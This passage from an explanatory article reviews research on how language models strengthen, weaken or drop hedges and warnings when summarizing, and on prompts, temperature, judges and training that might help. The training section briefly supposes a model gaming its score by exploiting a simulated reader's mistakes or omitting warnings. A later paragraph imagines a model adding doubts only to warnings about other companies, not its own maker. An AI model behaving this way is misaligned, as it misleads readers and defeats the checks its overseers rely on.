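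They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length. In the newspaper task, several models still made 45 to 55% of these findings firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in about 49% of rewrites of all lengths, so holding length constant seems to have made little difference. A model can replace a weak verb with a strong one without shortening the text. For example, one finding began "These studies provide evidence" that growth factors could help amputation wounds regenerate, and Claude's version began "Scientists have discovered".

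However, a summary of a ten-page report has to leave out much more than a rewrite of one sentence, so shortening probably explains more of the omissions than of the inflation. A better test would be to give the same model the same report with limits of 50, 100 and 200 words, then check whether hedges disappear faster than other details as the limit shrinks.

Writing in the style of science news clearly adds to the problem for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of findings when paraphrasing and 75% when writing for a newspaper. For GPT-5.4 nano, which mostly kept phrases such as "We find", the share rose only from 38% to 44%.

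Imitation of news writing can't be the whole explanation, because even the paraphrases changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of findings, depending on the model. In the newspaper task, models also changed certainty more often than journalists had, so they may have learned an exaggerated version of the style.

### Beliefs about the claim

To test the third explanation, Belem and colleagues measured how strongly each model supported or opposed each finding, then compared this with how the model's rewrite had changed the finding's certainty. The Kendall correlation was about −0.1, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, this means that if you picked two findings at random, the one the model supported more would also have the larger increase in certainty about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

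So a model's belief in a claim probably doesn't explain most everyday changes in certainty. But models rarely firmly reject published findings, and a weak overall correlation could hide a strong effect on a few claims. When Zahraei and colleagues chose claims that models disbelieved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized far fewer of them faithfully. Belief may therefore explain refusals and reversals better than it explains dropped hedges.

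A model's familiarity with a claim could affect whether it preserves the hedge, even if its belief in the claim does not. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may replace a hedged scientific claim with a firmer wording that appeared often in its training data, whereas a particular patient's findings never appeared there. This would fit another of their results, that models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often than that of scientific findings. Researchers could test the idea by comparing summaries of well-known findings with summaries of invented ones that have the same grammar and hedges.

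### Training that rewards confident answers

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. If the people rating the answers prefer confident ones, this post-training could teach the model to drop hedges.

The main evidence is *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues. As Belem and colleagues describe it, the paper compared models at different stages of training and found that a preference for phrases that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human feedback. Both the data on people's preferences and the reward models, which are programs that learn to predict what raters will prefer, penalized expressions of uncertainty.

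That research was about question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own doubt. A rater could reasonably prefer "Paris" to "I think it's Paris" and still want a medical summary to keep the word "possible". When Peters and colleagues surveyed people on how to report a typical positive result, most of those who chose a wording preferred "This study suggests" to a bare claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that post-training leads models to broaden conclusions. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, broadened fewer conclusions than other new models. This is weak evidence, because the Claude models weren't previews and did at least as well, and a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product.

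Recent models don't all tend to make claims sound more confident, either. The table shows how the largest models that Belem and colleagues tested from three companies changed scientific findings in the newspaper task.

| Model | Made firmer | Made weaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. All three models went through post-training, so post-training doesn't always produce inflation. The models might differ because companies reward different behavior in post-training, or because they use different text for the initial training.

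To find the cause, researchers would need to have one model summarize the same hedged texts at several stages of its training. Some developers of open models publish these intermediate versions. It would be strong evidence that preference training removes hedges if they began to disappear only after that stage and came back when researchers repeated it with raters who favored hedges. None of the experiments so far changes only the training.

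### Prompts that ask for accuracy or certainty

Asking for accuracy made most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested more likely to include broad conclusions in their summaries. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion after each of their three requests. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
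|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking models to avoid inaccuracies multiplied the overall odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of the summaries would otherwise have contained one, about 66% would contain one after the request. Claude was the only model that improved when given this instruction.

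Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether asking a model for accuracy backfires in the same way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant may make them think of it more often. But negative instructions don't always backfire. When Belem and colleagues added "Do not hallucinate" to a paraphrasing prompt, the share of findings that became firmer fell slightly, from 25.8% to 24.6%. Alternatively, models asked to be accurate may write more detailed summaries, which have more chances to include a broad conclusion. Counting the conclusions in each summary would test this.

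Prompts work better when they ask the model to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the average share of paraphrases that changed a finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share in the newspaper task fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

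The third instruction mostly corrected the direction of the changes. Without any of the added instructions, the paraphrases made 26.7% of findings firmer and 23.9% weaker. With all three, they made 19.4% firmer and 20.7% weaker.

Many of those remaining changes are probably small. With the original newspaper prompt, the judge rated the difference in certainty as clear, rather than slight, in only 4 to 16% of rewrites, depending on the model. It also sometimes reported a change between sentences meant to be equally certain. The 40% rate of changes therefore doesn't mean that 40% of readers would misunderstand the finding.

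The paraphrasing prompt's ban on copying phrases probably also made it harder to keep "may" or "suggests". A prompt for summaries should explicitly allow copying hedges, even if the model has to reword everything else.

Du and colleagues tried a longer instruction on hospital notes, telling models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. Among the medical conditions that appeared in the output, the share stated with their original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, to 63% at best.

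That understates the improvement in the handoff summaries, because the models also omitted fewer conditions. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all the source's conditions that reached the summary with their certainty unchanged.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 33% |

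Some of this gain may come from the scoring, which looked for listed phrases. A prompt that makes a model copy more of the source will score better even if the earlier paraphrases meant the same thing. The safeguards were also used together, so the results don't show which helped. For the versions written for patients, the same calculation gives a much smaller improvement, from 11–18% to 16–24%.

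Models can still keep hedges when they write in plain language. Belem and colleagues asked models to simplify a sentence from a radiology report while preserving all clinical information and adding no interpretations. Four of the five models changed the sentence's certainty less often than when they were asked only to paraphrase it. For GPT-5.4 nano, the rate was 25.8% when paraphrasing and 12.5% when simplifying. The detailed instructions may have helped, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

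Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report scientific results in the past tense. This would prevent one common way that summaries broaden a conclusion, but it would be wrong for a source that deliberately makes a general claim. If a paper concludes that smoking causes cancer, a summary that says it "caused cancer in the participants" is too narrow. An instruction to keep the source's tense would be safer.

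### Why a lower temperature gives conflicting results

At temperature 0, the least random setting, a model always picks the most likely next word or piece of a word. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at 0 than at 0.7, and recommend 0 for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted the certainty of more findings at 0 than with ordinary random sampling, mostly by stating them more firmly.

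Both results can be right because a low temperature strengthens whatever preference a model already has. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T).

Suppose a source says that a drug "may reduce" pain, and the model must choose "may" or "reduces" as the next word. The table shows how often two invented models would omit the hedge.

| Temperature | Model A, which slightly prefers "reduces" | Model B, which slightly prefers "may" |
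|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes model A worse and model B better. The models in the two experiments may have had different tendencies. The experiments also measured different things, and a sentence can keep its past tense but lose a hedge.

The benefit that Peters and Chin-Yee found is also somewhat smaller than it sounds. They describe broad conclusions as 76% less likely at temperature 0, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, not the probability. If 60% of summaries contained a broad conclusion at temperature 0.7, about 26% would at temperature 0, making broad conclusions 56% less likely.

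Du and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0, and the models still dropped many hedges. The setting isn't a dependable remedy, so anyone who wants to use it should test it on their own model and documents.

### Correcting tone and framing

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce several kinds of distortion, including changes of tone in summaries. The table shows results for some of these methods with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 1,000 Amazon reviews. The last column gives the share of summaries that were noticeably more similar to the first third of the review than to the middle third.

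| Method | Tone label changed | Favored the opening |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Tell the model to avoid changing the tone or omitting anything | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust randomness during writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarize each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |

The best method for tone reduced label changes by only 9 per 1,000 summaries, which could easily be chance. All four methods also made the summaries favor the opening more often. This matters for warnings because a review may mention a danger only near the end. The warning about tone did slightly better on news interviews, reducing label changes from 21.9% to 21.0%.

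Making negative words less likely would be a poor way to protect warnings. The method multiplies the relative probability of each word on a list by a fixed weight, so a weight of 0.5 makes a word such as "dangerous" half as likely relative to unlisted words. That could correct a summary that is too negative, but it would also weaken one that accurately reports a danger, so a correction for tone needs to depend on the source.

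In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) wanted summaries to preserve moral framing, the language that presents an action as right or wrong. They identified words in the source article that the summary should keep. If an article quotes campaigners who strongly condemn a climate plan, a summary that says only that they "criticized" it loses some of that framing.

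Researchers compared five prompts for summarizing 60 news articles. One asked for an ordinary summary, and another asked the model to preserve the moral framing. The other three gave the model a list of morally loaded words to keep where possible. The list came from the model itself, from a smaller model trained on human labels, or directly from human labels.

Llama 3 70B's summaries contained an average of 5.9 of these words with the ordinary prompt, 6.5 with the general instruction, 7.3 with the model's own list, 8.8 with the trained model's list and 10.0 with the human list. On automatic tests of overall quality, summaries made with word lists did about as well as the ordinary ones, and those made with the general instruction did slightly worse.

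Readers noticed much less of a difference. They marked the morally framed passages in each article and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries preserved them. The average rating was 3.15 for the ordinary prompt and 3.33 for the human list, although the number of preserved words had risen by about 70%. Liscio and colleagues also warn that a summarizer might add moral language to neutral passages.

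The same approach could work for hedges and warnings, but the model should list whole claims, such as "may cause liver damage", before it writes the summary. If it listed only single words, the summary could keep "may" but attach it to the wrong claim. Finding the claims may be easier than keeping them in the summary, since Gemini recognized most hedges when Du and colleagues asked it to but often dropped them when summarizing.

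### Checking a draft against its source

Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model reject rewrites that change the certainty of the source. They didn't try this, but their tests of a model judge give a rough idea of how well it might work.

Suppose a model makes 20 claims firmer and 20 weaker, and leaves 60 unchanged. At the error rates in those tests, the judge would flag about 38 of the 40 changed claims and 8 of the unchanged ones. Only 2 of the 54 claims that passed would be changed ones, so the share of changed claims would fall from 40% to about 4%. The judge would probably do worse on real summaries, because the researchers deliberately changed the certainty of the test sentences, and accidental changes can be harder to detect.

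Rewriting the flagged claims could introduce new errors, so the judge would have to check them again. If a claim failed two or three times, the program could quote the source's sentence instead. Quoting would make some summaries less elegant, but that is better than misleading readers about a drug's side effects.

The check should start with a list of warnings in the source, so that it also catches omissions. Developers should also measure the final result with human raters or a different judge from the one that selected the summaries. Otherwise the summaries will look better than they are, because the judge will miss the same errors both times.

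### Training a model to preserve certainty

Developers could train the model on pairs of summaries in which one preserves the source's certainty and the other doesn't.

| Source | Preferred summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may damage the liver | The drug may cause liver damage | The drug causes liver damage |
| The drug damages the liver | The drug causes liver damage | The drug may cause liver damage |

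The second pair is essential because a model trained only on the first kind could learn to put "may" in every sentence. Its summaries would then keep tentative claims tentative but weaken well-established warnings.

One common method, direct preference optimization, compares the model with a copy of itself from before the training. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a summary, and p₀ the probability that the old copy gives to it. Training increases the difference

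log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)].

The model becomes more likely to write the preferred summary relative to the rejected one. The two summaries should be similar in length and style, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer longer summaries instead of faithful ones.

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a summary, receives a score and becomes more likely to write summaries that score well. The score could combine general quality with a penalty for changes in certainty:

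score = quality − λ × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / n.

Here, δ is the change in certainty for each of n claims, and λ sets how much those changes matter. The vertical bars turn every change into a positive number. Without them, increases and decreases would cancel out. Suppose a summary makes four claims firmer by 0.2 and four weaker by 0.2. The ordinary average is

(4 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0,

so the summary would receive no penalty even though all eight claims are wrong. With absolute values, the average is 0.2.

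Penalizing a model only for changing warnings and hedges would also encourage it to omit them. If the model tends to make a particular warning too firm, it could improve its score by leaving the warning out. The penalty for omitting an important warning should therefore be at least as large as the maximum penalty for distorting it.

The score also depends on an accurate judge. Lee and colleagues found that some older models gave lower grades to correct answers that contained hedges. A model trained with such a judge would learn to remove the hedges that the penalty was supposed to protect.

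Belem et al. and Du et al. both suggest training of this kind, but neither tried it. Its main advantage over prompting is that ordinary users wouldn't have to know that hedges need protection. However, a model that learned to preserve hedges in hospital notes might still lose them in news stories.

### The model's confidence and the source's

Most research on training models to express uncertainty has a different goal, the calibration of the model's own answers.

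*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) describes a way to improve calibration with a simulated reader. One model writes a long answer to a question. A second trained model, the simulated reader, extracts the possible answers from the text and estimates how likely each one is. The writing model scores well if its text leads the reader to make good forecasts. This rewards it for sounding confident when it is likely to be right and doubtful when it isn't. A further penalty keeps the writing model close to its original behavior, which makes it harder for it to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

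A summarizer needs a different score because a summary should convey the source's confidence even when that confidence is unjustified. Suppose a press release says that a new battery will "almost certainly" double a car's range, and readers take this to mean a 95% chance. If only 40% of such promises come true, a well-calibrated answer about the battery should lead readers to estimate 40%, but a faithful summary should lead them to estimate 95%. The simulated reader could still help, but training would have to reward the summarizer for minimizing the difference between the reader's estimates from the source and from the summary.

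Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that even a simple prompt can improve calibration. They asked models factual questions and measured the average gap between the confidence expressed in the answers' wording and how often the answers were right. For GPT-5 mini on a hard set of questions, telling the model to hedge when uncertain reduced the gap from 48 to 34 percentage points. Training a small Qwen model on examples of hedged answers also helped. These experiments don't show whether the models would keep another writer's hedges.

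Models also use their own hedges inconsistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. Then they calculated the model's average confidence when it used each hedge.

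These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on similar questions but less well on other kinds. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model's "probably" can therefore express a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked hedges came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

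A reader who sees "The drug may damage the liver" in a summary can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from the source or the model. Attribution would make clear that it belongs to the source, as in "The manufacturer says the drug may damage the liver." Any uncertainty from the model should go in a separate sentence.

### Should a summary correct an overconfident source?

An advertisement might say that a supplement "cures migraine" when its only evidence is a survey of 20 customers. A faithful summary would repeat the claim at full strength, whereas a well-calibrated one would say there is little evidence that the supplement works.

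The argument for correction is that readers often make decisions from summaries without seeing the source. Someone with migraine wants to know whether the supplement works and may not care how an advertisement phrased its claim. Repeating "cures" could lead that person to spend money on a useless product or to stop taking an effective medicine. If a model can identify good reasons to doubt the claim but omits them, the summary lacks information the reader would want.

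One argument for fidelity is that the model may be wrong. New research sometimes overturns earlier findings, and a model that relies on its training data could weaken a correct warning because the warning is unfamiliar. The best model without search guessed the climate panel's confidence level correctly less than half the time. Readers also need to know what a source claims to criticize it, compare it with another source or decide whether to trust its author. A summary that changed "cures" to "may help" in an advertisement without saying so would make the advertisement look more responsible than it is.

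Peters and Chin-Yee favor fidelity when someone asks only for a summary, and this seems right as a default. It doesn't require the model to keep quiet about a serious error, because the summary can report the claim at its original strength and then add a labeled comment:

"The advertisement says the supplement cures migraine. Comment from the AI: The only evidence it gives is a survey of 20 customers, which can't show this."

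The reader learns what the advertisement claims and why that may be wrong. If the comment is mistaken, the reader still has the original claim. Researchers can also separately check the summary against the source and the comment against the evidence.

Comments take up space, however, and readers may stop paying attention if every summary includes several. A model could also use comments selectively, for example by adding doubts to warnings about its own maker but not to warnings about other companies. Researchers could detect this with the swap test for AI warnings if they counted the comments as well as the changes to the summary.

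A reasonable rule would be to add a comment when an error could affect someone's health, safety or money, or when the user asks for an evaluation. The label identifying the comment as the AI's should stay if another model summarizes the text again. Otherwise, the next summary could attribute the AI's doubts to the advertisement, or drop the comment and repeat only the claim that the supplement cures migraine.
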